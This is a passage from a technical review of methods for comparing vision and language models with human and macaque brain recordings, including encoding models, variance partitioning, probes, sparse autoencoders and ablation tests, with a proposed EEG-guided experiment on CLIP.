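Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, used brain recordings to interpret language models, whereas neuroscientists usually use models to interpret the brain. Neuroscientists already know roughly what some brain regions do, so if one layer of a model predicts activity in a region that combines words into larger meanings, and another layer doesn't, the first layer probably contains more information about those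 larger meanings. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, cite this work for the finding that intermediate layers are usually among the best at predicting brain activity.

Dong and Toneva (2023), in *Vision-Language Integration in Multimodal Video Transformers (Partially) Aligns with the Brain*, applied the approach to a model that learned from video, text and sound together. They compared the model with fMRI recordings of people watching a popular TV show, covering brain regions that handle one kind of input and regions that combine several. They found evidence that visual input helps the model fill in missing language. Fine-tuning the model on a task that requires inferences from vision and language together made its joint representation match the brain better. They concluded that such models combine vision and language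 in ways that are partly relevant to the brain. The fine-tuning result is the more interesting one because a deliberate change to the model moved the match in the expected direction.

An EEG version of the argument has to rely on what the brain processes when, instead of where.

### Encoding models and variance partitioning

The usual tool is an encoding model fitted by ridge regression. Let $X$ be a table with one row of model features for each training picture, and let $y$ be the voltages that those pictures evoked at one electrode and one moment. Ridge regression finds the weights $w$ that minimise

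$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, which stops a regression with thousands of features from fitting the noise. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data. They then predict the voltages for the test pictures and correlate the predictions with the recorded voltages. The square of this correlation, $r^2$, estimates the share of the variance that the features explain.

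Two very different sets of features can have the same $r^2$, so researchers use variance partitioning to find out whether they explain the same part of the response. They fit one encoding model with feature set $A$, one with feature set $B$ and one with both. The variance unique to each set, and the variance $C$ that they share, are

$$U_A=r^2_{AB}-r^2_B,\qquad U_B=r^2_{AB}-r^2_A,\qquad C=r^2_A+r^2_B-r^2_{AB}$$

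For example, in ReTarget, Gabor filters and the final layer of an image encoder each predicted the EEG with a correlation of 0.70 at their best time points. Suppose both figures applied to the same electrode and moment, so that each set of features explained 0.49 of the variance. If the two sets together explained 0.52 of the variance, the final layer would add only 0.03 to the Gabor filters, and 0.46 would be shared. If they together explained 0.70 of the variance, the final layer would add 0.21. We can't tell from the two separate correlations which case is true.

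Kolling and Toneva give a real example, using fMRI from seven people who listened to stories. One set of features came from a middle layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B. The other consisted of ratings of each word in context on 65 interpretable properties, such as colour, motion and pleasantness. The language model explained 0.039 of the variance, the ratings 0.028, and both together 0.039. The variance unique to the language model was therefore 0.011, while the variance unique to the ratings was 0.0007, too small to show in the rounded totals. The shared variance was 0.028, or 71% of what the language model explained. Most of this match therefore involves information that a list of named semantic properties can capture, which the language model's score alone would not show.

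They also removed properties from the list to see which ones mattered. Removing the 20 most important properties together reduced the shared variance by 27%, but the losses from removing the same properties one at a time added up to only 17%. When one property is missing, others that correlate with it can take its place. Removing one feature at a time therefore tends to underestimate how much each kind of information contributes.

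Like retrieval, variance partitioning can't separate meaning from appearance where the two are correlated, as they are in ordinary photographs. Semantic features can therefore make a small unique contribution even if meaning plays a large role. Their unique contribution also depends on the appearance features in the comparison, since any aspect of appearance those features miss can count as semantic.

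Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, used the method on models much closer to today's multimodal assistants. They recorded fMRI from 32 people playing Atari-style games. They then gave the game frames to two vision-language models and two models fine-tuned for taking actions on a screen, with a prompt that asked either for an action first or for step-by-step reasoning first. With the same prompts, the two kinds of model predicted whole-brain activity about equally well, but they differed clearly in what their own activity contained. In the vision-language models, the action prompt contributed 12.4% of unique variance and the reasoning prompt 9.5%. In the action models, the figures were 25.6% and −8.2%. A real share of variance can't be negative, so the −8.2% means that adding the reasoning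 features made predictions on held-out data worse, which can happen when features add little new information.

### When semantic content appears in EEG

*The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (Rong, Gifford and colleagues, 2025) compared visual and semantic features directly on THINGS-EEG2. The visual features came from five stages of CORnet-S, a network trained to recognise objects. For the semantic features, GPT-4V wrote five descriptions of each picture, averaging about 26 words each, and a text-embedding model turned them into numbers. Rong and colleagues reduced each set of features to 1,000 numbers per picture, then fitted ridge regressions for every person, electrode and time point, using the visual features, the text features or both.

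The visual features predicted the EEG best at 110 milliseconds, and the text features at 365. The timing of the text peak is uncertain (95% confidence interval 185 to 370 milliseconds), but the gain from adding the text features to the visual features had a clearer time course, beginning at about 160 milliseconds and peaking at 365. The gain from adding the visual features to the text features peaked at 90 milliseconds. The pattern held in all ten people.

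When Rong and colleagues matched descriptions to the wrong pictures, the descriptions gave no improvement, so the gain doesn't come just from having more features. The object's name alone helped from about 180 milliseconds, though less than a full description. Nouns and adjectives from the descriptions also helped, but verbs did not.

This is the best EEG evidence so far that the recordings contain semantic content as well as appearance, but some of the gain may still come from appearance. The descriptions mention backgrounds, parts and materials, and adjectives often name visible properties. If CORnet-S missed a colour that the description mentioned, the analysis would attribute its effect to the text features. The result for object names is more convincing because a name is the same for every photograph of the object. A stricter test would add Gabor filters, HOG and colour histograms to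 the visual features and check whether the late contribution of the names remains.

The estimated start of semantic content also depends on the analysis. The text features began to contribute at 145 milliseconds under partial correlation, which removes what one set of features explains before testing the other, and at 300 milliseconds under variance partitioning. Rong and colleagues adjusted the explained variance for the number of predictors, but the formula they give yields impossible values for 1,000 predictors and 200 test pictures, so it is unclear how they applied it. The peak at 365 milliseconds is more reliable than any of the starting times because it appears in all three analyses.

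CLIP's image encoder predicted the EEG less well than the combined visual and text features, and the gap was largest at about 365 milliseconds. When Rong and colleagues combined CLIP's image and text encoders, the largest gap moved to about 100 milliseconds. This suggests that text can supply some information about the late response that a linear regression can't get from CLIP's image encoder alone.

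These results also suggest that EEG alignment studies should include electrodes over the sides of the head (TP9, TP10, P9 and P10) and activity below 12 cycles a second, where the text features contributed most. Many retrieval systems keep only 17 electrodes, and none of these four is among them. A study restricted to those 17 may find mostly information about appearance partly because it has discarded the recordings with the most semantic information.

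### Layers and image patches

Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, used encoding models to compare eight vision models on THINGS-EEG2, this time with the usual 17 electrodes. Six were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, and two were vision transformers, which exchange information between patches. Baghel and colleagues reduced the features to 3,000 numbers per picture and predicted the EEG from these by ordinary linear regression. The table gives a selection of the scores, each of which is the correlation between predicted and recorded EEG, averaged over electrodes, at the time point where it was highest.

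| Model and features | Best single layer | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.654 | 0.677 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.653 | 0.670 |
| MoCo (a ResNet-50 trained without labels) | 0.646 | 0.673 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| CLIP transformer, summary only | 0.448 | 0.476 |
| CLIP transformer, summary and all patches | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| DINOv2 transformer, summary only | 0.448 | 0.477 |
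| DINOv2 transformer, summary and all patches | 0.660 | 0.656 |

AlexNet, which dates from 2012 and recognises objects much less accurately than its successors, had the highest score with all layers combined. But the best versions of the eight models scored between 0.640 and 0.677, and each average had an uncertainty of about 0.05, so the scores are too close to rank the models reliably.

The choice of features within a transformer mattered far more than the choice of model. Combining CLIP's summary with the features of every patch raised its score from 0.476 to 0.640. Averaging the patch features first gave almost no gain, so the improvement depends on where each feature is in the picture. Retrieval systems often align EEG with the summary alone, which leaves out much of what the transformer shares with the brain's response. But location is mostly a matter of appearance, since moving an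 antelope across the picture doesn't change what animal it is.

In the convolutional networks, early layers predicted the EEG best and final layers predicted it worst. The deep layers of the transformers kept a stronger match after about 200 milliseconds, especially when all patches were included. Baghel and colleagues suggest that training a network to sort pictures into fixed categories makes its deep layers discard information that the brain keeps. Their results fit this explanation poorly, because MoCo and the convolutional version of CLIP showed the same decline without such training. The loss of location information in the final layers of convolutional networks may explain more of the decline.

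Scoring each model at the time when it performs best also favours visual appearance over meaning. With all layers combined, every model's score peaked between 111 and 118 milliseconds, before the text features in Rong and colleagues' study added anything. A study of semantic content should report a separate score for a later window, such as 300 to 400 milliseconds.

### Predicting the model from the brain

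All these encoding models predict brain responses from the model's features, an approach called forward predictivity. A high score shows that the model contains features that account for the responses, but it doesn't measure the rest of the model. Suppose one neuron responds to redness and another to roundness, and a model has ten units, two for those properties and eight for unrelated ones. The model predicts both neurons perfectly, but the neurons can predict only two of its units.

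*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) measured this second direction by fitting regressions from neurons to each model unit. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the pathway for recognising objects. The experiment used 1,320 pictures of things such as bears, faces, apples and cars (York University, *Rethinking brain like artificial intelligence a new study reveals hidden mismatches*, 2026). Models predicted the neurons much better than the neurons predicted the models, but between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to come only from recording a small number of neurons, because that limitation also applies between monkeys.

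In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) call the model units that neurons predict well "common" and those that neurons predict poorly "unique". They found that the best-predicted units accounted better than the worst-predicted ones for how well humans and macaques tell objects apart. The same was true of the monkey neurons that other monkeys' neurons predicted best. A researcher could use the split between common and unique units to decide which to investigate further, although a correlation with behaviour doesn't show that the model itself relies on the common units.

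Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether training can reduce the asymmetry. They combined the variance explained in the two directions, $R_{\text{fwd}}$ and $R_{\text{rev}}$, into a single index that Muzellec and Kar had introduced:

$$\mathrm{BPI}=\frac{2\,R_{\text{fwd}}\,R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}}+R_{\text{rev}}}$$

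In the example with ten units, forward predictivity is 100% and reverse predictivity is 20%, which gives an index of 33%. A simple average would give 60% and make the model look much more like the brain.

Kostousov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures without labels, then compared one layer's responses to 3,200 pictures with recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex. Reverse predictivity, the share of variance in the model's units that the neural responses explained, was only 12%. They then added a training penalty that used no brain data and concentrated the layer's variation in fewer directions. Reverse predictivity rose to 29%, and the index rose from about 20% to 31%.

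Kostousov and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of forward predictivity as modest, but it must have been fairly large. An index of 31% and reverse predictivity of 29% imply forward predictivity of about 33%, while the original figures imply well over 40%. The index rose partly because the model varied in fewer ways and explained less of the brain. The penalty helped the common units most, which they defined as the 20% that the neurons predicted best. Reverse predictivity for these units reached 45%, while the unique units, the 20% predicted worst, gained much less.

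With EEG, reverse predictivity means decoding the model's features from the recording, as Fei and colleagues did with a linear regression from EEG to CLIP. A study can calculate it separately for each unit and report which units the EEG predicts. High scores are informative, but units with low scores are better labelled "unrecovered" than "unique", because the brain's response to the same property may not reach the scalp. A low average is also hard to interpret, because a few electrodes can't be expected to recover thousands of noise-free values.

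Which units count as common or unique also depends on the model's coordinates. In the earlier three-model example, Model A had separate numbers for redness and roundness, while Model C had their sum and difference. If the EEG contained information only about redness, Model A would have one common and one unique unit, but the EEG would partly predict both of Model C's units. Researchers should therefore also look for the combinations of units that EEG predicts best, particularly in a final embedding such as CLIP's, where individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning.

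### Brain-to-brain agreement as a standard

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a test that a model passes if its internal activity differs from a person's brain activity no more than one person's differs from another's, and if its behaviour meets the same standard. A score then shows how the model compares with a person, which a comparison with chance doesn't. If people's brain activity agrees at 0.3, a model that scores 0.3 matches a person's brain activity as well as another person's does.

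The result depends on how researchers measure agreement between people. Comparing people in pairs sets a low standard because both recordings are noisy. A model has no noise of its own, and may match a person's recording better than another person's recording does for that reason alone. Comparing one person with the average of the others reduces this advantage and sets a higher standard.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* used both standards to compare 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people, who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The models included CLIP, video models and 26 versions of one network trained for different tasks. The study counted a model as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. For most brain regions, several models tied for best despite having different designs, training data and objectives.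 The best models matched or exceeded the agreement between pairs of people when the study used linear regression, but fell short of it when the study used representational similarity.

The study then applied a stricter test based on how each region relates to the others. For example, one person's V1, the first visual area of the cortex, might have a similarity of 0.5 with another person's V1, 0.3 with a middle area and 0.1 with a late one. These three numbers are the region's alignment pattern. A model layer with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.96. A layer with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 is just as similar to V1, but its pattern has a correlation of −0.87 with V1's. This second layer probably contains general information that many regions share, and would be a poor model of V1 in particular.

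The real patterns covered 19 visual regions and were very consistent between people. Every model fell short of that consistency. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models, had the highest overall scores but reproduced the patterns poorly for most regions. Requiring both a good score and a good pattern left far fewer candidates for most regions.

The brain-to-brain standard is easy to adopt for EEG because all ten people in THINGS-EEG2 saw the same pictures. A researcher can fit a regression from one person's EEG to another's on the training pictures, then compare its accuracy on the test pictures with the model's. The regression also corrects for some differences in anatomy. Cross-region patterns are harder to transfer because each electrode mixes signals from several regions, but time windows could replace regions. A layer that matches the response at 110 milliseconds would then also have to match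 each of the other windows to the same degree as another person's response at 110 milliseconds does. This test would first require evidence that the patterns across time windows are stable between people, as the fMRI patterns across regions are.

### Which parts of the response a model recovers

Two models can also predict a brain region's response equally well while capturing different parts of it. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) developed recovery profiles to detect this. They used fMRI from eight people who saw the same 515 photographs several times, and analysed seven early and middle visual areas in each half of the brain.

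They first split the repeated responses to each picture into two averages and predicted each from the other. Patterns of activity that come back reliably in these predictions are the reproducible dimensions of the response. Each dimension $j$ gets a weight $\omega_j$ for how reliably it comes back. They then predicted the same responses from a model or from another person's brain, and calculated how fully the predicted patterns contain each dimension. This recovery, $c_j$, runs from 0 to 1. The coverage of the first $k$ dimensions is

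$$\mathrm{Coverage}_k=\frac{\omega_1c_1+\omega_2c_2+\dots+\omega_kc_k}{\omega_1+\omega_2+\dots+\omega_k}$$

Suppose three dimensions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that recovers only the first two has a coverage of 0.9 over all three, and one that recovers only the first and third has 0.7. Plotting coverage for each $k$ gives the recovery profile, which here would show that the second model misses the second dimension.

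In the real data, the first three dimensions accounted for 88.6% of the total weight. Another person's brain covered 0.96 of the first dimension and 0.87 of the first ten. Nakamura and colleagues then compared trained networks with untrained, randomly weighted networks of the same design. In 29 pairs, the trained and untrained networks' prediction accuracies were within 0.01 of each other. The profiles in 23 of these pairs differed by more than those of equally accurate human brains usually do, and the difference favoured the trained network in 21 of the 23.

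When an untrained network predicts the brain's response as well as a trained one, accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Recovery profiles can, but Nakamura and colleagues don't say what any dimension means, and the weights reflect reliability rather than importance to the person. The profile also describes the brain's response, not the model. To learn about the model, researchers would have to examine which combinations of features produced the predictions in the fitted regression.

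The method needs repeated recordings, which THINGS-EEG2 would provide with its 80 showings of each test picture. Each response would be a list of voltages across electrodes and time points. Early responses to edges are probably the most consistent part of the list, so they would get the most weight. Computing separate profiles for early and late time windows would keep the early responses from hiding the later ones. With only 200 test pictures, dimensions with small weights would be hard to estimate.

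### Whether the brain and the model change in the same way

Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, tests changes between pictures instead of the pictures themselves. If replacing a mug with a cow shifts the brain's response in one direction and the model's activity in another, the two shifts should correspond. The method first describes a change $\Delta$, such as a difference in animacy, in a third embedding outside both systems. One regression, $\Phi_B$, predicts the resulting change in the brain, and another, $\Phi_M$, predicts the change in the model. A third, $\eta$, translates brain activity into model activity. The score compares the direct route to the model with the route through the brain:

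$$\mathrm{NVS}=\frac{\text{average of }\lVert\eta(\Phi_B(\Delta))-\Phi_M(\Delta)\rVert}{\text{the same average after shuffling the changes}}$$

A score of 0 means the routes agree perfectly, and 1 means they agree only at chance level. Kamitani also calculates the score in the other direction, from model to brain, and averages the two scores.

The data were fMRI recordings from five people and activity from three image-recognition networks. The third embedding came from CLIP's text encoder, DINOv2 or DreamSim. The table gives the average over all three embeddings and the result with DreamSim alone.

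| Change between pictures | Three embeddings | DreamSim only |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Texture | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Fineness of detail | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Brightness | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Curvature | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Real-world size | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Kamitani reports that animacy is the change brains and networks share most clearly. But CLIP's text encoder and DINOv2 contained no usable information about several of the visual properties, which raises the averages for those properties (lower is better). DreamSim was the only embedding with usable information about all six properties, and with it animacy (0.37) scored only slightly better than texture (0.40). The evidence that brains and networks share semantic changes more clearly than visual ones is therefore weak, and real-world size, the other semantic property, scored worst.

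The results for individual layers and brain regions are stronger. Changes in brightness and other simple properties transferred best between early visual cortex and shallower layers, while animacy and size transferred best between later visual areas and deeper layers. These results locate different kinds of information in different parts of the model, which overall similarity scores can't do.

The shared embedding could still create some of the agreement, since the method predicts both changes from it. When Kamitani instead found a direction for each property separately in the brain and in the model, agreement was close to chance. Kamitani argues that two separately fitted directions needn't represent the same change. That is reasonable, but it means a good score always depends on the shared embedding and can't establish that the brain and model match independently of it.

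An EEG study could calculate the same scores for successive time windows. If the fMRI pattern carries over, changes in brightness should match best between early responses and shallow layers, and changes in animacy between later responses and deep layers. In ordinary photographs, though, changing animacy also changes appearance, and Kamitani notes that sharper tests will need new brain recordings in which researchers control the changes.

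## Testing the model directly

Interpretability researchers read and change the numbers inside a model to learn what information it contains and which parts of that information affect its output. These methods don't need brain recordings, so they are the baseline for judging what an EEG match adds.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal activity. To find out whether CLIP's embedding separates animals from other things, a researcher computes the embeddings of labelled photographs, trains a probe on them and tests it on new photographs. High accuracy shows that the probe can identify animals from the embedding, but it may show little about CLIP, because a powerful probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from a representation that preserves the details of the input, including the raw pixels.

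In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this problem. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random label. If "dog" was assigned the label for past-tense verbs, it kept that label in every sentence. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

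| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large network also learned most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the network barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

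Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with any task. An EEG study that ranks layers by retrieval accuracy runs a similar risk, because a layer can rank highest if individual photographs are easy to identify from it.

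The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as still a standard baseline, but selectivity can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.48% of random labels right. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a control score depends only on the probe. A model that makes each word easy to identify also makes random labels easy to learn, whichever probe is used.

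Researchers now also design control tasks to test for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a problem directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed it.

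An EEG study could do the same with colour by shuffling the training recordings among pictures with similar colours. An EEG encoder trained on these pairs could learn only what the pictures in each group have in common. Its accuracy would show how well colour, and anything that goes with it, can identify the right picture.

### Random networks as alignment targets

Like a strong probe, an EEG encoder might score well with almost any target. Copying the control task exactly wouldn't help detect this, because no encoder can predict random vectors for new pictures, so the control would always look reassuring.

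A randomly initialised image network is a better control. It has the same design as the trained model but has learned nothing from pictures or captions. It still applies the same filters to every picture, so similar pictures get similar outputs and an EEG encoder can generalise to new ones. The gap between its accuracy and the trained model's measures what training contributes. For instance, if a random version of CLIP scored 50% at the layer where the trained version scores 70.8%, only about 21 points would depend on anything CLIP had learned.

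There seems to be no published retrieval score for such a target on THINGS-EEG2, which is a serious gap. The score would probably be well above chance, since hand-made features reach 76.4%. In encoding, Gifford and colleagues obtained peak correlations of 0.66 to 0.67 between the recorded EEG and predictions from four trained networks. In their supplement, they show that untrained networks also explained a significant portion of the variance.

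Training usually improves a model's match with the brain. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) followed the image model DINOv3 through its training and found that its average correlation with fMRI responses rose from 0.03 to 0.09. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) compared models with recordings from electrodes implanted in people's brains. Trained models matched the recordings better than randomly initialized ones at all 278 electrodes in the comparison, by 0.107 on average.

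Raugel and colleagues also found that the match with early visual areas, and with MEG from the first 200 milliseconds, developed after relatively little training. The match with later responses and with areas at the front of the brain took much longer to develop. A barely trained network might therefore be able to achieve a retrieval score that depends mostly on early responses.

Even the benefit of training has been in doubt for V1, the first visual area. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that an untrained network matched fMRI from V1 better than a trained one, although it recognised objects only 10% of the time, compared with 75% for the trained one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) then showed how much this result depends on the analysis. With ridge regression, the trained network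 matched V1 better in both of the fMRI datasets tested. With representational similarity on the first dataset, 14 of 28 versions of the analysis gave a clear difference, with five favouring one network and nine the other.

In the same study, a simple description of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than every network under ridge regression. Beating a random network isn't enough to show that a match depends on meaning, because training also improves a network's response to edges and textures. A study therefore needs hand-made features as a second baseline.

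A fair comparison uses the same layer and number of dimensions for both networks, and several sets of random weights. It should also include results with and without a trainable projection on the image side, because the projection can make the random network look better than it is.

Another useful control, between a random network and a fully trained one, is a network trained on real photographs with randomly assigned labels. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* included such a network. Comparing it with a normally trained network helps separate the effect of exposure to natural images from the effect of learning real categories. For CLIP, the equivalent would be to train a small version on shuffled captions.

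### Splitting an embedding into named features

A probe can find only what a researcher decides to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It rewrites an embedding $z$ as a much longer list $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,z+b),\qquad \hat z=W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and $b$ to make $\hat z$ as close to $z$ as possible. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used four times as many features as there were numbers in the model's activity, with 32 active at a time. An embedding of 1,024 numbers would have 4,096 features. The autoencoder might rebuild a strawberry's embedding from one feature for red things, one for fruit and 30 others. Researchers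 name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied the method to CLIP and similar models. On a benchmark based on a large user study, the new features were more likely than the models' original units to respond to just one kind of thing. The size of this improvement depended mainly on the number of features and on how few could be active at once. *SAE++* (2026) extends the approach to visual concepts at several levels inside multimodal language models.

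These features have some known weaknesses. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites research on language models in which sparse features often did worse on practical tasks than the original activity, and notes that most autoencoders for CLIP cover only the image encoder. When researchers trained autoencoders on the space that pictures and captions share, most features responded only to pictures or only to text. A feature that responds to photographs of strawberries but not to the word "strawberry" may represent how strawberries look rather than a concept shared between pictures and text.

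*Sparse CLIP* trains CLIP to have sparse features from the start and reports that these features work for both pictures and text with little loss of performance. Because this training produces a new model, its features don't explain the older CLIP models that EEG studies use.

The names also depend on the assumption that the model organises its information so that few features are active at a time. Different sets of features can describe the same information equally well, as the earlier example of Models A and C showed, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to favour a set in which few are active. If the model doesn't organise its information that way, the tidy features come partly from the method.

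Even so, sparse features would make an EEG result easier to interpret. A study could report that EEG predicts CLIP's features for food and red things but not for tools, rather than reporting only a single accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) did something similar with language models and brain activity, and found that semantic features alone recovered 94% of the best encoding performance. With photographs, a researcher would still have to check that EEG predicts the food feature when colour and texture are held constant.

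### Changing the model's activity

A model can contain a feature without using it, so researchers test for use by changing the feature and watching the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation, which removes activity from a model, to studying patients with brain damage. If damage to one region impairs a behaviour, the region probably contributes to that behaviour.

The simplest way to remove a feature is to set it to zero, but the feature may never normally be zero, so the model may fail only because its activity has become unusual. Replacing the feature with its average over many pictures disrupts the model less. Researchers can also copy in the feature's value from another picture, which keeps the value realistic.

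Removing any directions from a model's representations does some damage, so the result needs a comparison. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model keeps track of the length of a line of text. The researchers removed the directions that represented the number of characters so far and, separately, the same number of random directions. Removing the character count did much damage only where a line break should have come next. This is strong evidence because the damage appeared where the interpretation predicted it. When the researchers changed the count instead of removing it, the model broke lines in different places.

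Interventions can also show how a feature in an image encoder affects an assistant's answers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* steered the text written by LLaVA by altering sparse features in CLIP's image encoder, which LLaVA uses. EEG alignment alone can't provide this kind of evidence because it doesn't change anything in the model.

### Composition as a test case

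A picture of a dog chasing a cat contains the same animals and action as one of a cat chasing a dog, so telling them apart requires recognising which animal is chasing the other. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) tested whether models could choose the right caption when the alternative reversed such a relation. CLIP chose correctly for 56% of spatial relations and 61% of verbs, where guessing gives 50%. It treated captions much like a bag of words, an unordered collection.

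This is unsurprising because, during training, CLIP can usually match a caption to its picture without using word order. For example, only one caption in a random batch is likely to mention a dog, a cat and chasing.

Failure at caption matching may be another case where information is present but not used. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) examines how CLIP connects attributes to objects, such as which of two objects is red. It reports that CLIP resembles a bag of words when it compares images with text, but not within either one. A probe on the image embedding could therefore succeed where caption matching fails.

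These failures still matter in late 2026 because many EEG studies use CLIP encoders as their target, and the published weights of those encoders haven't changed. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) lists further weaknesses in CLIP-type models, including negation and counting. It also cites systematic failures on basic visual patterns in assistants, many of which use CLIP as their image encoder. But today's assistants pass the picture to a language model that can use word order, so CLIP's 56% is weak evidence of how well they would do, and each assistant needs to be tested separately.

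A bag-of-words model can nevertheless match EEG very well. Suppose a model represents a picture by adding up one vector for each thing it shows:

$$z=v_{\text{dog}}+v_{\text{cat}}+v_{\text{chasing}}$$

Both chase pictures get the same embedding, so the model can only guess between their captions. But the 200 test pictures in THINGS-EEG2 each show one main object. For a strawberry, the sum might be $v_{\text{strawberry}}+v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{leaves}}$, which has no roles to confuse. As long as the 200 sums differ, an EEG encoder that predicted them well enough could reach 100% retrieval accuracy, even though the model's accuracy on reversed relations would stay at 50%.

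The EEG recordings also can't expose the model's failure to tell who is chasing whom. People see this easily, but a brain response to a single strawberry involves no such relation. A simple caption test reveals the failure in minutes, without participants.

### Removing what the EEG predicts

EEG and interventions could be more informative together. The EEG would select a part of the embedding, and removing that part would show what the model uses it for. The removal could work as follows:

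1. Compute the embedding $z$ and the averaged EEG response for every training picture, and subtract the average from each.
2. Make a table $C$ of the covariance between every number in the embedding and every EEG measurement.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions in the embedding that covary most strongly with the EEG. Keep the first $k$ as the columns of a matrix $U_k$.
4. Remove those directions from each embedding, leaving the average $\bar z$ in their place:

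$$z'=z-U_kU_k^{\top}(z-\bar z)$$

For example, suppose the embedding minus its average is (5, 0) and the EEG predicts the direction (0.6, 0.8). This difference extends 0.6 × 5 = 3 units in that direction. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component in that direction.

The choice of $k$ is critical. Removing every direction in $C$ would eliminate all linear relation with the EEG in the training data. But noise makes almost every direction covary slightly with some measurement, so with 1,024 numbers in the embedding and 2,125 in the EEG, removing them all would usually remove the entire embedding. Researchers should remove only the directions that the EEG also predicts for held-out pictures, and predicts better than it does when the picture-EEG pairs are shuffled.

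*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) used this kind of removal to find out which properties of the signal networks trained on EEG rely on, and it is a good template. Its controls included removing an equal number of random directions and removing a set computed from shuffled pairs. For an image embedding, the random directions should also account for about as much variation as the directions being tested, because removing 20 random directions out of 1,024 removes only about 2% of the variation on average, while removing the 20 that EEG predicts best might remove far more. A third control would remove the directions that Gabor filters, HOG and colour predict.

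The researcher would then test CLIP on several tasks, such as naming objects, naming colours and choosing between reversed captions. If colour naming got worse but object naming didn't, the EEG match would mostly involve appearance. If object naming declined more than it did after removing the directions that hand-made features predict, that would be much better evidence for shared semantic content than a retrieval score. No change would be hard to interpret, because other directions might contain the same information. A decline can be ambiguous too, because the same directions may also carry unrelated features, as *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* warns.

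As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment with EEG and a vision-language model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work with EEG, but it concerns text. The researchers used recordings of people completing sequences of icons, such as AAABAAA followed by B, and gave text versions of the same puzzles to 17 language models. For each of the models' attention heads, which are components that move information between words, they measured how closely the similarities between its responses to eight kinds of sequence matched those in the EEG. They then removed heads, starting with the best match.

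Removing the attention heads that matched the EEG reduced accuracy by up to 12.8 points more than removing random heads, with about a quarter of all heads removed. Removing heads chosen for their effect on the answer reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than random removal, with only an eighth removed. Across all heads in a model, the correlation between EEG match and effect on the answer averaged just 0.017. Some heads attended to the same symbols that people looked at, but removing those heads reduced accuracy less, on average, than removing random heads.

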